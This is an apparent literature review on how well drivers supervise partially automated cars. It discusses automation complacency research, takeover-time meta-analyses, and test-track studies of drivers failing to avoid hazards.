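*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes industrial process plants where designers automated whatever they could and left operators the tasks they couldn't work out how to automate. The operators then had to watch the machine and take over when it failed. Citing Mackworth, Bainbridge concluded that even a highly motivated person can't keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. She wanted alarms to do this monitoring, but then somebody has to notice when an alarm isn't working.

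Manual skills fade without use, so an experienced operator who has mostly been watching may have become inexperienced by the time they take over, when the process probably needs unusual handling. Automatic control can also hide a fault by compensating for it until it no longer can. Bainbridge therefore argued that automatic systems should fail obviously, but a car that fails to detect a stationary queue does not. Operators of the most successful systems also get the least practice, so those systems may need the greatest investment in training.

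Bainbridge also thought the response to a failure should depend on how fast it develops. With several minutes, an operator can work out what is wrong and shut the process down. If a failure takes only a few seconds and comes without warning signs, she wanted a reliable automatic response. If engineers couldn't provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought they shouldn't build the process.

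Every failure timed in the previous section takes only a few seconds. But Bainbridge acknowledged that in somewhat slower failures, well-practiced manual responses can give the operator more time, and braking is among the responses drivers have practiced most. Braking helps at a red light, but less in the middle of a left turn, where it may be the wrong choice.

### The 1993 reliability experiment

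Bainbridge's paper made its argument without an experiment. Ten years later, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, measured how well people catch an automated system's mistakes. In two experiments, a total of 40 people worked on a simple PC flight simulation for four 30-minute sessions. They kept a target centred with a joystick and manually moved fuel between tanks, while software monitored the gauges.

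Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, had already described in detail what appears to be one of these experiments, which had 24 participants. Sixteen times every ten minutes, the pointer on one of four gauges shifted from its normal position. When the software caught the fault, a red light came on and the software fixed it within 4 seconds. When the software missed a fault, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had 10 seconds to spot the pointer and press a key. These failures were unannounced, but participants had more time to respond than a driver would have.

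The participants knew that the software was imperfect and that they had to catch any faults it missed. For some, its reliability stayed constant, at either 14 or 9 faults caught out of 16. For the others, it switched between those two levels every ten minutes.

In the first ten minutes the groups didn't differ significantly, but in every later ten-minute block the people with variable software did better. According to the 1993 paper, a substantial gap opened at about 20 minutes. After the fourth block, the variable group caught more than 80% of the faults that the software missed, while detection in the constant group stayed low. For the last 20 minutes, the experimenters switched off the software's monitoring. The constant group then improved but still didn't reach the variable group's level.

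The 1992 report rules out several simpler explanations. Both groups did equally well when they monitored the gauges by hand, and they reacted equally fast. The variable group also did no worse at tracking or fuel management, so its members hadn't neglected those tasks to watch the gauges.

When monitoring the gauges was the only task, people caught failures very efficiently, whether or not the software's reliability varied. The misses therefore depended on other work competing for their attention.

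Perhaps most oddly, the constant group did no better with software that missed 7 faults in 16 than with software that missed 2. The experiment shows that people watched a machine less when its reliability never changed, although many take it as proof that people watch better machines less. Parasuraman and colleagues had predicted this effect of constant reliability from the work of the psychologist Langer, who argued that people form a fixed view of a device when they first encounter it and that routine reinforces that view.

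Even the better software missed a fault every five minutes on average, while the car in the earlier red-light example misses a light about every hundred days. No laboratory session reproduces an interval that long, so applying the result to cars requires a large extrapolation.

### Complacency and the degree of automation

Parasuraman and the psychologist Dietrich Manzey reviewed such findings in 2010 in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*. They describe automation complacency as checking an automated system less often than some standard requires, and so missing a malfunction or reacting to it late. In this report's narrower definition, the standard is the system's actual error rate. According to the review, people with several tasks shift attention from the automated one to those they do by hand. Both experts and novices do this, and simple practice doesn't stop it.

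Their model also contains a feedback loop, which a failure can break. Because the machine usually works, a person who checks it less usually comes to no harm, and this encourages them to check it even less.

Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2014), in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*, pooled 18 experiments to see how human performance changes as the machine does more of the work. With more automation, routine performance improved, but people understood the situation less well and did worse when the automation failed. These losses were most likely once the machine selected actions rather than only analysing information. Partial driving automation goes further, because it also carries out the actions. The experiments came from fields such as aviation and process control, not driving.

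The engineer David Kaber has questioned how useful this scheme is for design. Wickens (2017) argues in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After* that simplifying and elaborating the scheme can address some of his concerns.

Even if drivers correct a smaller share of a better machine's errors, the better machine may still be safer. The rate of uncorrected errors is the machine's error rate multiplied by the share of errors the driver fails to correct. Suppose one car misses 10 red lights in 1,000, and its wary driver fails to correct 2% of those errors. Together they run 0.2 red lights per 1,000. A better car misses only 1 in 1,000, but its driver fails to correct half of those errors, so together they run 0.5 per 1,000. A third car that misses 1 in 10,000 runs only 0.1 per 1,000 even if nobody is watching. These rates are invented, but they show how the most dangerous system could be one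 that works well enough for drivers to stop paying attention but still makes too many errors to go unsupervised.

### Four mechanisms

Fatigue, competing tasks, learned trust and losing track of the traffic situation could each cause a driver to miss a red light. They should affect drivers at different times, though, so in principle researchers can use road data to tell them apart.

#### Fatigue from sustained watching

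If fatigue is the cause, supervision should worsen as a trip goes on and recover after a break. How reliable the car has been shouldn't matter much, so an owner would watch as well at the start of the hundredth trip as the first.

Takeover experiments can't easily test this, because a warning interrupts the driver's watching. *Automation Aftereffects* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2022) found that drivers on a test track began steering no later after 14 minutes of automation than after 4.5 minutes. But these drivers had been playing a game instead of watching the road, and they received a takeover request.

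#### Attention moved to other tasks

Competing tasks can distract a driver as early as the first minute. A driver with nothing else to do should supervise fairly well, as people did in the 1993 experiment when monitoring the gauges was their only task, but should do badly with a phone in hand. Even without a phone, a driver can still daydream, which makes the single-task result less reassuring.

The times in the previous section allow a rough estimate of how often a driver with divided attention would brake in time. Suppose the driver glances up for an instant every 5 seconds and, after seeing the failure, needs 1.3 seconds to start braking, the mean that Savolainen and colleagues found in emergencies. For a queue in plain view at 70 mph, the driver has 4.0 seconds to start braking, so a glance has to fall within the first 2.7 seconds, and the chance of that is 54%. At a red light at 35 mph,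 the driver has 2.0 seconds, so a glance has to fall within the first 0.7 seconds, and the chance is 14%. Real drivers may time their glances to the traffic lights, which would raise the 14% figure.

#### Learned trust

Trust in the automation builds up over many trips. If trust is why drivers stop watching, a new owner would watch closely and an experienced owner would watch less closely, even when rested and not distracted by another task. The first failure after a long period without one would be the most dangerous, and the driver would watch more closely after it.

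However, a run without errors is weak evidence of reliability. A car that misses one red light in a thousand has a 37% chance of stopping at a thousand in a row. If drivers of such cars met ten red lights a day, more than a third of them would see no missed light in their first hundred days, so they couldn't tell their car from one that never misses.

Research on visual search suggests that people who are looking for something miss it more often when it is rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had people look for tools among other objects, as a baggage screener might. Searchers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Fleck and Mitroff (2007) found that the effect largely disappeared when searchers could correct their last response, which a driver can't do once the car has gone through a red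 light. Their finding suggests that many of the misses were hasty key presses.

Vigilance experiments have found a similar effect. In one by Baddeley and Colquhoun, described by Klein and Feltmate, people looked for a slightly larger disc in a row of six. When targets were common, people reported more of the real ones but also more false ones, so rarity seems to have changed their expectations more than their ability to see the targets. In several experiments covered by the National Academies chapter, people who had trained with frequent signals did better in later tests than people who had trained with rare ones, however common the signals were in the test. A driver who learned on an error-prone version of a system may therefore watch the next version more closely than a driver who starts with that one.

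#### Loss of the current picture

People who control a process keep track of what it is doing and what it will do next. Bainbridge called this knowledge "working storage" and noted that manual operators sometimes came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build it up. Someone who has to take over quickly can act only on minimal information.

In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995), Endsley and Kiris had people make decisions in a car-navigation task with the help of an expert system. When the system failed, those who had left the most to it took longer to decide and had understood the situation less well. Endsley and Kiris blamed the shift from actively processing information to passively receiving it.

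On this account, a driver whose eyes return to the road still needs time to work out where other road users are, and may respond late or choose the wrong manoeuvre. Automation doesn't necessarily cause this loss. In another experiment in the 1992 report, people alternated between ten minutes of manual control and ten minutes with one of their three tasks automated, and they showed no significant loss when they took that task back. But while software did the task, they noticed only 25 to 50% of the small deviations the experimenters had built in.

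### Complacent or sensible?

The word "complacency" sounds like blame, and the engineering psychologist Neville Moray thought researchers used it too freely. In *Monitoring, complacency, scepticism and eutactic behaviour* (2003), he argued that an observer is complacent only if they check a system less often than an ideal observer would. Missing a signal doesn't prove complacency, because even an ideal observer with several things to watch will miss some. If a system hardly ever fails, checking it rarely may be the best use of limited attention.

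A simple model makes his point. Suppose failures come at random at a rate λ, the driver must look within a time w to catch one, each look costs c in effort or lost time, and each missed failure costs C. If the driver looks at intervals L that are no shorter than w, they catch a share w/L of failures, and the total cost per second is

c/L + λC(1 − w/L)

The best policy is to look once every w seconds when λCw is greater than c, and never to look when it is smaller. As a machine improves, its failure rate λ falls, and once λCw drops below c, a perfectly rational person stops watching.

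The 1993 experiment partly fits Moray's view. The experimenters had told people to focus on tracking and fuel, and shifting attention away from the gauges is a reasonable way to do that. But a rational sampler would have looked more often at software that missed 7 faults in ten minutes than at software that missed 2, and would have caught a larger share of its misses, which the constant group did not do. The variable group also caught far more failures without any measurable loss on its other tasks, so closer watching seems to have had almost no downside.

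The model also fits drivers poorly in other ways. They don't know λ, and, as the 37% figure shows, they can't learn it from a few months of good driving. Part of C also falls on pedestrians and people in other cars, so a driver who counts only their own risk may rationally stop watching far too early for everyone else's safety.

In *Human factors and folk models* (2004), Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel criticised the concept of complacency itself as a folk model, a familiar label for behaviour that doesn't provide a mechanism to explain it. If an investigator says that a pilot missed a warning because of complacency, and the only evidence of complacency is the missed warning, the explanation is circular. The coding manual for NASA's aviation incident reports defined complacency as "self-satisfaction which may result in non-vigilance", which is open to this criticism because nobody can observe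 self-satisfaction after the event. Even Parasuraman and colleagues conceded in 1992 that the term was poorly defined.

Defenders replied by measuring the behaviour separately from its outcome. In *Misuse of automated decision aids* (2008), Bahner, Hüper and Manzey compared the number of readings people looked up before accepting a computer's diagnosis of a fault with the number needed to verify it. People who had experienced failures of the aid during training checked more. This comparison provides the standard Moray demanded and largely answers the charge of circularity, because checking can be insufficient even when the computer is right.

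The criticism still applies to crashes. Calling the driver complacent adds nothing to the fact that they didn't brake unless there is a record of where they were looking and how the car had behaved before the crash.

### What to expect on highways and in cities

On a monotonous highway, a supervising driver has few reasons to act and plenty of time to become bored. Fatigue should grow with the length of the drive, and little on the road draws attention away from a phone or a daydream. Highways may also encourage distraction because drivers can often look away for 3 seconds and find the traffic much the same when they look back. Hours of steady lane keeping make the car's behaviour about as constant as that of the software in the 1993 study.

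City driving should help to hold drivers' attention, because they have lights, pedestrians and turns to watch and, if the system still makes frequent mistakes there, regular errors to correct. If a car errs at one intersection in ten, a driver who crosses twenty a day will see about two errors a day. Errors that frequent are tiring, but they keep the driver from trusting the car too much.

If the same car improves to one error in a thousand intersections, the driver sees an error about every fifty days but still has to check all twenty intersections each day. Vigilance researchers distinguish signals, which call for a response, from background events, which the observer has to check but not respond to. According to the National Academies chapter, people detect signals better when signals are frequent and worse when background events are frequent. Improving the car removes nearly all the signals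 but none of the background events. On this reasoning, drivers supervising the system in cities could become less attentive as it improves, even if the streets stay the same.

Laboratory studies of complex displays disagree about whether performance declines over time. Jerison used three displays and found a decline from the first signal. Adams and colleagues gave people between 6 and 36 sources to monitor and found little or no decline over several hours, although people missed signals throughout. A busy street might therefore keep a driver's performance steady, though not necessarily good. In experiments, people also do worse when they don't know where a signal will appear, and they pay more attention to the places where signals are most likely. A driver who has learned that the car hesitates at left turns may watch it closely there and miss it running a red light on a straight road.

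Losing track of what is happening around the car should also be more dangerous in a city, where a light can change or a pedestrian can step off the kerb in the few seconds that a driver looks away. A short wait at a red light also tempts drivers to look at their phones, just when they need to notice if the car sets off too early.

If fatigue dominates on highways, drivers should miss more late in a trip than early on. If learned trust dominates in cities, they should miss more after months of ownership than in the first weeks. In that case, an afternoon test of people new to the system would make city supervision look safer than it is.

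## How long drivers take when the car asks them to take over

In most takeover experiments, a volunteer sits in a driving simulator and reads, plays a game or watches a film while the car drives, until they get a takeover request, a signal to take control. With a request, volunteers don't have to notice for themselves that something is wrong, which is the hardest part of a supervising driver's job. Researchers have run far more experiments with a request than without one, and the results still show how long people need for the remaining steps of a takeover.

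### The 129 studies

Zhang and colleagues looked for every study in English or German that timed drivers from a takeover request, or from a critical event on the road, until they braked, steered or pressed a button. They found 129 studies, 116 of them from 2015 or later, with 4,556 participants in total. The drivers had their hands off the wheel and their feet off the pedals. Zhang and colleagues excluded experiments that required a hand on the wheel, as some Level 2 systems do.

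The studies produced 520 average takeover times, only 34 of them from conditions without a takeover request. The overall average is 2.72 seconds, but the individual averages range from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. In one fast experiment, people took 0.87 seconds to brake for a conspicuous red stop sign. In the slowest, the car counted down from 60 seconds and the drivers did not hurry. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a review of 100 articles, gives the same range and average, but takes both from the earlier meta-analysis.

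Zhang and colleagues estimated what speeds drivers up or slows them down by comparing pairs of conditions within the same study and by fitting a statistical model to all 520 averages to separate the factors. The model's estimates below use a baseline of 2.15 seconds, for a Level 3 driver who is looking at some other task and hears an urgent request.

| Change | Difference within studies | Model estimate |
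|---|---|---|
| More time, or a less urgent situation | +1.35 s | +1.28 s |
| Device held in the hand | +1.33 s | +0.56 s |
| Visual task with the hands free | +0.29 s | +0.20 s |
| Other traffic to consider | +0.49 s | +0.43 s |
| Request with sound, not just a visual signal | −1.41 s | −0.51 s |
| Second takeover instead of the first | −1.00 s | Not in the model |

The within-study figures for traffic and sound each come from five or fewer studies. Vibration helped about as much as sound. The two estimates for handheld devices differ widely, probably in part because the model counts the visual task on the device separately. In other experiments by Zhang and colleagues, drivers took longer to move their arms back to the wheel than to perceive and understand the request. This may explain why holding a phone delays drivers more than watching a film on a mounted screen.

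Listening tasks and mentally demanding tasks had no significant effect on average takeover time, but they can still affect how well drivers take over. Qin cites an experiment by Gold and colleagues (2016) in which drivers doing another task reacted as fast as those without one but took over less well.

In the pooled averages, drivers doing another task take over more slowly, though only by a few tenths of a second when their hands are free. Under a theory that Qin attributes to Young and Stanton, the opposite may happen, because attention shrinks when a job demands little of it, leaving a driver with nothing to do less able to take over than a busy one.

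Age had no consistent effect on takeover time. In an experiment by Körber and colleagues with 36 drivers over 60 and 36 younger ones, the younger group took 2.58 seconds in light traffic and the older group 2.41. In dense traffic, the younger group took 3.52 seconds and the older group 3.41. The older drivers also braked more often and harder, and stayed further from a collision. Li and colleagues, who had people read while the car drove, found older drivers slower, at 4.33 seconds against 3.61. Zhang and colleagues suspect that takeover time depends largely on motivation, and that cautious older drivers make up for slower reflexes by stepping in promptly.

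Practice matters most for interpreting the averages. In 92 of the 129 studies, the same people went through more than one condition. Many of the published averages therefore mix a first, surprised response with later ones. A supervising driver who faces a dangerous failure after months without one is more like a volunteer in the first trial than in later trials.

Another meta-analysis, of 51 studies at Levels 2 and 3, conflicts with some of these findings. Drivers took over about 11% faster for each step up in traffic volume, and more slowly after urgent requests. Each extra second of time budget was associated with a takeover time only 1.8% longer. Traffic, urgency and secondary tasks tend to vary together across experiments, so it is hard to isolate the effect of any one of them in a pooled analysis.

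### Drivers hurry when they have to

Drivers tend to take over faster when they have less time, so subtracting the 2.72-second average from the time available can give the wrong safety margin. In a 2013 experiment by Gold and colleagues at 120 km/h, drivers with a 5-second time budget took 2.10 seconds on average, and drivers with 7 seconds took 2.89. Using the 2.89-second average to predict the margin for a 5-second budget would give 2.1 seconds, but those drivers actually had 2.9 seconds left after taking over.

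Liang and colleagues list several other experiments that varied the time budget:

| Speed | Time budgets tested | Average takeover times |
|---|---|---|
| 120 km/h (Gold and colleagues) | 5 and 7 s | 2.10 and 2.89 s |
| 110 km/h | 4 and 8 s | 2.28 and 2.80 s |
| 97 km/h | 4 and 7 s | 1.75 and 1.79 s |
| 72 km/h | 4.5 and 7.5 s | 2.07 and 1.91 s |
| 64 km/h | 5, 8 and 10 s | 2.05, 2.45 and 2.60 s |
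| 60 km/h | 3, 7, 11 and 15 s | 2.07, 2.98, 3.47 and 3.08 s |

In four of the six experiments, drivers given the least time to take over were clearly the fastest to respond. In the other two, drivers given more time responded about as fast or slightly faster.

Takeover times vary widely when nothing on the road requires a quick response. In a study described by EE World, Eriksson and Stanton had 26 people aged 20 to 52 drive a simulated motorway at 70 mph, with and without a distracting task, and sent takeover requests at random intervals of 30 to 45 seconds. Drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to resume control. The upper figure overstates how long drivers need, because those with time to spare check their mirrors or adjust their seat first.

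Drivers can respond only so fast, though, and those who hurry often control the car less well. Zhang and colleagues cite several experiments, including Gold's, in which drivers with little time or a high mental workload responded fast but braked or steered violently. In the analysis of 51 studies, shorter takeover times were also associated with harder acceleration and braking, more wandering in the lane and somewhat more crashes. A short takeover time can be a sign of danger, because the most urgent situations produce both fast responses and crashes.

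The extra 2 seconds in Gold's experiment also helped drivers more than the averages suggest. At 120 km/h, a driver who can only brake, at 7 m/s², has to start at least 2.4 seconds before reaching the obstacle. The average driver acted only about half a second before that point with a 5-second budget, and 1.7 seconds before it with a 7-second budget. Even so, Gold and colleagues thought that drivers with a 7-second budget had a poor grasp of the traffic around them.

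### The slow tail

Average takeover time is a poor measure of safety, because the slow drivers are the ones who crash. Takeover times typically cluster at the fast end, with a long tail of slower ones. Suppose the average is 2.5 seconds and the standard deviation is 1 second, close to what Körber and colleagues measured in light traffic. If the times follow a lognormal curve, which is commonly used for data with this shape, half the drivers take over within 2.3 seconds.

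If these drivers had the 4.0 seconds calculated earlier for a stationary queue at 70 mph, the average driver would have 1.5 seconds to spare, but 8% would act too late. With the same average and a standard deviation of half a second, fewer than 1% would be late.

In the studies that Zhang and colleagues pooled, the standard deviation of takeover time rose with the mean, with a correlation of 0.82, so anything that slows the average driver probably slows the slowest drivers even more. In their model, holding a device multiplies takeover time by 1.26. If it increases both the mean and the standard deviation by that factor, the average rises to 3.15 seconds, still well within the 4.0 seconds available, but the share of drivers who act too late rises from 8% to 21%.

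Published averages also tend to leave out drivers who never respond. If 2 in every 100 drivers ignored the request, the average in the first example would still be 2.5 seconds, but about 10% of drivers would fail to act in time. Zhang and colleagues warn that crashes may come from extreme cases, such as a driver who has fallen asleep, and that their data can't show how much time is safe.

In a case closer to city supervision, the model's coefficients give an average takeover time of about 1.8 seconds for a Level 2 driver who has no other task and hears an urgent request with other road users nearby. If the spread is again 40% of the average, roughly 30% of such drivers would take longer than the 2.0 seconds available at a red light at 35 mph. Some might respond faster than this estimate, since the model counts any time budget of up to 8 seconds as urgent. But the calculation also assumes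 an audible warning at the moment the car should start braking, and a car that has missed the light would not give one. The Level 2 estimate is based on only 62 of the 520 averages.

### From the first touch to full control

Many experimenters measure takeover time up to the moment the driver turns the wheel by 2 degrees or presses the brake pedal by 10% of its travel. A driver can do either without knowing what is in the next lane. Drivers also take about the same time to get ready in different situations, according to two experiments that Liang and colleagues cite, perhaps because putting the hands back on the wheel is largely a reflex. Deliberate control depends more on the situation.

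Drivers take much longer to return to watching the road normally than to put their hands back on the wheel. *How should drivers’ use of Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) be assessed?* (Bazilinskyy, Heikoop and colleagues) cites a 2024 on-road study by Pipkorn and colleagues in which drivers needed at least 15 seconds before they looked at the road ahead as much as in normal manual driving. At 35 mph, a car covers 235 metres in 15 seconds, and in a city it often reaches another intersection within that distance. A driver who has just corrected one mistake may therefore still be watching the road less than normal when the next situation arises.

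Researchers have no agreed way to decide when steering is back to normal. Eriksson and Stanton measured how much the steering angle varied and how far the car strayed from its lane position, while others used changes in the car's speed and heading. Researchers also disagree about how to judge a takeover. Gold and colleagues counted a long minimum time to collision as a success, but Radlmayr and colleagues objected that drivers often achieve it by braking abruptly.

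The time budgets that researchers recommend give a rough idea of how much of a takeover comes after the driver's first action. Liang and colleagues subtracted average takeover times from the recommended budgets in ten experiments. Drivers took 2.65 seconds on average to act, which left a buffer of 6.00 seconds, so the recommended budgets were more than three times as long as the takeover times. In a separate experiment with buffers of 3 to 6 seconds, 4 seconds was the shortest that kept collisions below the experimenters' limit.

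*Status and Challenges of Level 3 Automated Driving Systems* (Hua, Antona-Makoshi and Neurauter, 2025) reports that earlier studies considered about 7 seconds enough for a safe takeover, while the UN rule for Level 3 lane-keeping systems requires at least 10. The paper finds no universally accepted threshold. More time isn't always better, because drivers may mistake a very early request for a false alarm and ignore it.

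### Handing over before a left turn

Qin's dissertation at the University of Wisconsin-Madison studies takeovers before left turns across oncoming traffic at signalized intersections, which most takeover research ignores. In the scenario, a Level 3 car approaching the intersection detects that it can't handle the turn and asks the driver to take over. Qin used earlier takeover experiments to predict how drivers would behave, without testing any drivers in this situation, and fed the predictions into a traffic simulation.

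Qin collected average response times by lead time, the time between the request and the point where the automation can no longer drive. These averages come from 21 studies with 2,056 participants and give more weight to larger studies.

| Lead time | Takeover time | Braking time | Steering time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 to 2.8 s | 2.11 s | No data | 1.60 s |
| 3 to 6 s | 1.89 s | 2.22 s | 1.93 s |
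| Over 6 and up to 8 s | 2.98 s | 2.56 s | 3.14 s |
| Over 8 s | 3.67 s | 3.27 s | 2.18 s |

The columns draw on different sets of studies, so some comparisons between them make no sense. For example, drivers given 6 to 8 seconds to respond appear to brake before they take over. In the takeover column, which is more informative, drivers given less than 3 seconds were no faster than those given 3 to 6, which suggests that many people can't take over in less than about 2 seconds.

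These averages show how much lead time matters when a car approaches an intersection at 35 mph. If the request comes 8 seconds before the stop line, the car is 125 metres away. An average driver, who takes 2.98 seconds to take over, still has about 79 metres, which is enough to stop comfortably. If the request comes 3 seconds before the line, the average driver acts with about 17 metres left, which is just enough to stop by braking hard, and any slower driver ends up in the intersection.

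Qin then trained a machine-learning model on 32 studies with 1,295 participants, filling in missing values with averages from similar studies. The model predicted a takeover quality score, which is a weighted sum of the driver's braking rate (0.8) and a second term (0.2) that grows with speed and steering angle and shrinks as more time remains before a collision. The car's speed and the lead time affected the predictions most, followed by driver age and secondary tasks. The type of alert affected them least.

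Qin predicted takeover time, braking, steering and time to collision for 48 combinations of lead time, age group and secondary task, all at 35 mph. Qin then turned the predictions into probability distributions for VISSIM, a program that simulates individual vehicles. Qin varied the traffic volume and the share of automated cars in the simulation, and measured delays, queues, differences in speed and conflicts between vehicles at the intersection.

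The method assumes that a left turn is much like any other takeover. Qin concludes that what triggers a request hardly matters, and that a driver's response depends only on when they have to take over and how much they have to brake and steer. But a driver turning left also has to find a gap in oncoming traffic, which the model's inputs don't include, and may have to choose between stopping and continuing.

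The model explained 98% of the variation in its training data, but with so few studies a flexible model can do that and still predict new situations poorly. Qin chose the 0.8 weight because it gave the smallest prediction error, so the score doesn't necessarily reflect what is most dangerous in a left turn.

These predictions, even if right, are for drivers whom the car warns before the turn. Qin expects a system known to have trouble with such turns to give drivers enough notice. By the earlier calculations, a supervising driver who has to correct a turn already under way has only 0.8 to 1.5 seconds, which is less than any average in Qin's table.

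### Few experiments on city streets

Researchers usually test time budgets in highway driving. Liang and colleagues' overview of time budgets gives speeds for ten experiments. The slowest was 60 km/h (37 mph), and six used 97 km/h or more. Zhang and colleagues coded 18 features of each study, but not road type or driving speed, so their averages can't show how a takeover at a traffic light differs from one on a highway.

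The analysis of 51 studies finds longer takeover times on highways than in cities. City drivers may well have responded faster because they were more alert, but the experiments may also have given them less time. Hua and colleagues, by contrast, think that 10 seconds is often enough for a driver with an easy secondary task, but that city driving and sudden obstacles may require longer.

Some research on intersections examines why people take over. *Trust vs. takeover*, from the University of Minnesota Center for Transportation Studies, describes an online survey of 271 people about J-turns, rural junctions where drivers turn right and then make a U-turn instead of crossing a busy road. The researchers wanted to know whether people take over because the layout itself scares them or for some deeper reason. Such a survey can help explain why people take over, but it can't measure how long they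 take to do it.

### Test drivers and real roads

Only 5 of the 129 studies used a real car. A simulator lets researchers repeat a dangerous situation exactly without hurting anyone, but volunteers know they are safe and may feel less urgency. Bazilinskyy and colleagues cite research in which drivers responded faster on real roads than in simulators. Volunteers also know that the experimenters are interested in takeovers, which should make them faster than an owner who has used the system for months without incident. These biases work in opposite directions but may not cancel out.

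Professional test drivers are considerably faster than most volunteers. Dixit and colleagues, cited by Qin, analysed 1,330 disengagements (handovers from the automation) and found that safety drivers took 0.85 seconds on average. Favarò and colleagues examined 1,143 cases reported by four manufacturers, whose averages ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds. Liang and colleagues calculate an overall average of 1.14 seconds from these data.

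These figures come from test drivers, who expect failures and whose job is to supervise the car. Even so, some of them respond slowly. The standard deviation around Dixit's average is 0.70 seconds. If the times follow a lognormal curve, about 6% are longer than 2 seconds, which would be too late for a car approaching a red light at 35 mph.

In the study by Bazilinskyy and colleagues, eight professional driving assessors rode through real Dutch traffic jams in the back of a modified car. A screen showed them the view from the front, and a hidden human driver simulated a Level 3 system. The assessors received 54 non-urgent and 34 urgent takeover requests, and took over another 43 times without being asked. They kept checking the mirrors and neighbouring lanes even though a Level 3 system would have let them look away. But the system was new to them, and they were thinking aloud for an experimenter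 in the next seat, who reminded them to keep talking. Both conditions may have kept them more attentive than an owner alone in a familiar car would be.

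## What drivers do when the car fails without warning

In Level 2 cars, failures without a takeover request are probably more common than failures with one, as Wang, He and colleagues note in *From Awareness to Intent* (2026). Failures without a request are hard to study because a volunteer who has seen the car fail once may expect it to fail again.

*Behavioral Research and Practical Models of Drivers' Attention* (2021), a literature review, cites an early experiment in which 75% of participants couldn't keep the car in its lane after the automation switched off without warning. *The automation effect* (Pipkorn, 2020), a thesis from Chalmers University of Technology, reviews early simulator studies of adaptive cruise control, which handles speed but not steering. Drivers using it braked later for a hazard than people driving manually. It is less clear whether automated steering adds to the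 delay. One experiment found poorer responses with it, but two others found little or no difference.

### Looking at the hazard and hitting it

*Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor and Tivesten, 2018) reports three experiments in which 106 Volvo employees supervised a car on a Swedish test track. The car followed a robot-driven car along a rural road at up to 70 km/h, with no other traffic. After 30 minutes, the car ahead swerved around a filled garbage bag or an inflatable car in the lane.

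Drivers could first see the object from a curve, 14 seconds before they would reach it. The car ahead then hid it until about 3 seconds before impact. Braking hard from 70 km/h, at 7 m/s², takes 27 metres, which a car covers in 1.4 seconds at that speed. A driver who hadn't noticed the object until it reappeared therefore had about 1.6 seconds to start braking, and about as long to start swerving.

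In the first experiment, the car braked by itself, so nobody could crash. The experimenters gave 30 drivers only brief instructions to supervise, and the car never reminded them to watch the road. Eleven of them looked away for more than 8 seconds at a time, although they had no phones, and one was asleep when the object appeared. Only one driver steered before the car began to brake, but the drivers had only about a second to do so.

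In the other two experiments, the car didn't brake for the object, but it did remind drivers to look at the road when they had looked away for too long. Of the 76 drivers in these experiments, 21 (28%) hit the object. Because the sample is small, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 19% to 39%.

More teaching made little difference. In the second experiment, 16 people read a two-page manual about the system's limits and their own responsibility, and 5 of them crashed. In the third, 60 people had a half-hour lesson with videos, one of which explained that the car doesn't detect obstacles on the road and that the driver must brake or steer. Sixteen of the 60 crashed.

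The reminders made drivers look at the road more. Between 10 and 15 seconds before the object, drivers with reminders had their eyes on the road 93% of the time, compared with 76% for those without. But all five drivers who crashed in the second experiment were looking at the road for the whole of the last 5 seconds.

In the third experiment, however, looking away still mattered. In the last 5 seconds, 38% of the drivers who crashed glanced away (about 6 people), compared with 7% of those who didn't crash (about 3 people). Roughly two thirds of the drivers who glanced away therefore crashed, compared with a fifth of those who kept looking. Because nearly everyone kept looking, most of the crashes still happened to drivers who were watching.

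### Hands on the wheel

Half of the drivers in the third experiment had to keep their hands on the wheel as well as their eyes on the road. Nine of these 30 crashed, compared with 7 of the 30 who only got reminders to look at the road. The difference is far too small to show that the hands-on rule does harm, but groups this small also can't rule out a moderate benefit, such as a crash rate 10 percentage points lower.

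Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021) examined the responses step by step in *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*. Drivers who crashed were later at every step. Requiring drivers to keep their hands on the wheel neither prevented crashes nor made them respond earlier. Pipkorn reports in her thesis that one third of drivers responded late or not at all, and crashed.

That third probably isn't an independent finding. The same Swedish project funded both pieces of work, and both used the same manoeuvre and garbage bag, so Pipkorn and colleagues seem to have analysed the same drives in more detail.

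In a simulator experiment with 91 people who also had to work on a visual task, however, a hand on the wheel did help them respond to hazards. Holding the wheel may save time for a distracted driver who understands that they have to act, but it can't help a driver who thinks the car is about to steer.

### The same manoeuvre with a takeover request

Pipkorn and colleagues report that all 17 drivers avoided a collision in a test-track experiment comparing short and long periods of automation. The drivers had been playing a game, but the takeover request came before they could see the road works ahead, and they steered through the road works about as well as they did after driving manually.

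If the true crash rate had been 28% here too, the chance that all 17 drivers would avoid a crash would have been less than 1%, so luck is an unlikely explanation. However, road works are a different hazard from a bag that suddenly appears.

A later experiment removed that difference. Pipkorn's 2021 presentation for the European research project L3Pilot lists a test-track study with the same swerving lead car and a stationary object, but with a takeover request 9 or 18 seconds before the collision point. Nobody crashed when the car made a request. In *It's about time! Earlier take-over requests in automated driving enable safer responses*, Pipkorn, Tivesten and Dozza argue that making the request earlier also makes drivers' responses safer.

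A takeover request gives the driver more time and removes any doubt about whether the car will deal with the hazard. These experiments can't separate the two effects, since a driver with 9 seconds' notice has both advantages over one who sees a bag 3 seconds away.

### Why they didn't act

Victor and Tivesten attribute the crashes to what they call an expectation mismatch. The drivers saw the object but expected the car to brake or steer, because it had driven well for half an hour. A supervising driver who sees a bag in the lane has to decide whether the car will avoid it, whereas someone driving by hand knows they must do it themselves. Waiting to see what the car does uses up the 1.6 seconds.

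The drivers' own accounts support this explanation. Eleven of the 16 drivers who crashed in the third experiment said they had realised too late that they had to act. One driver in the second experiment had been about to steer around the bag but held back, thinking the car would. On a seven-point scale, the drivers who crashed rated their trust in the car's ability to handle the situation at 6.2 on average, while the others rated it at 3.8.

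Those ratings are weaker evidence than they look, because the drivers gave them after the event. Drivers who had just hit the inflatable car had a reason to say they trusted the system, while those who had just had to intervene had a reason to say they didn't.

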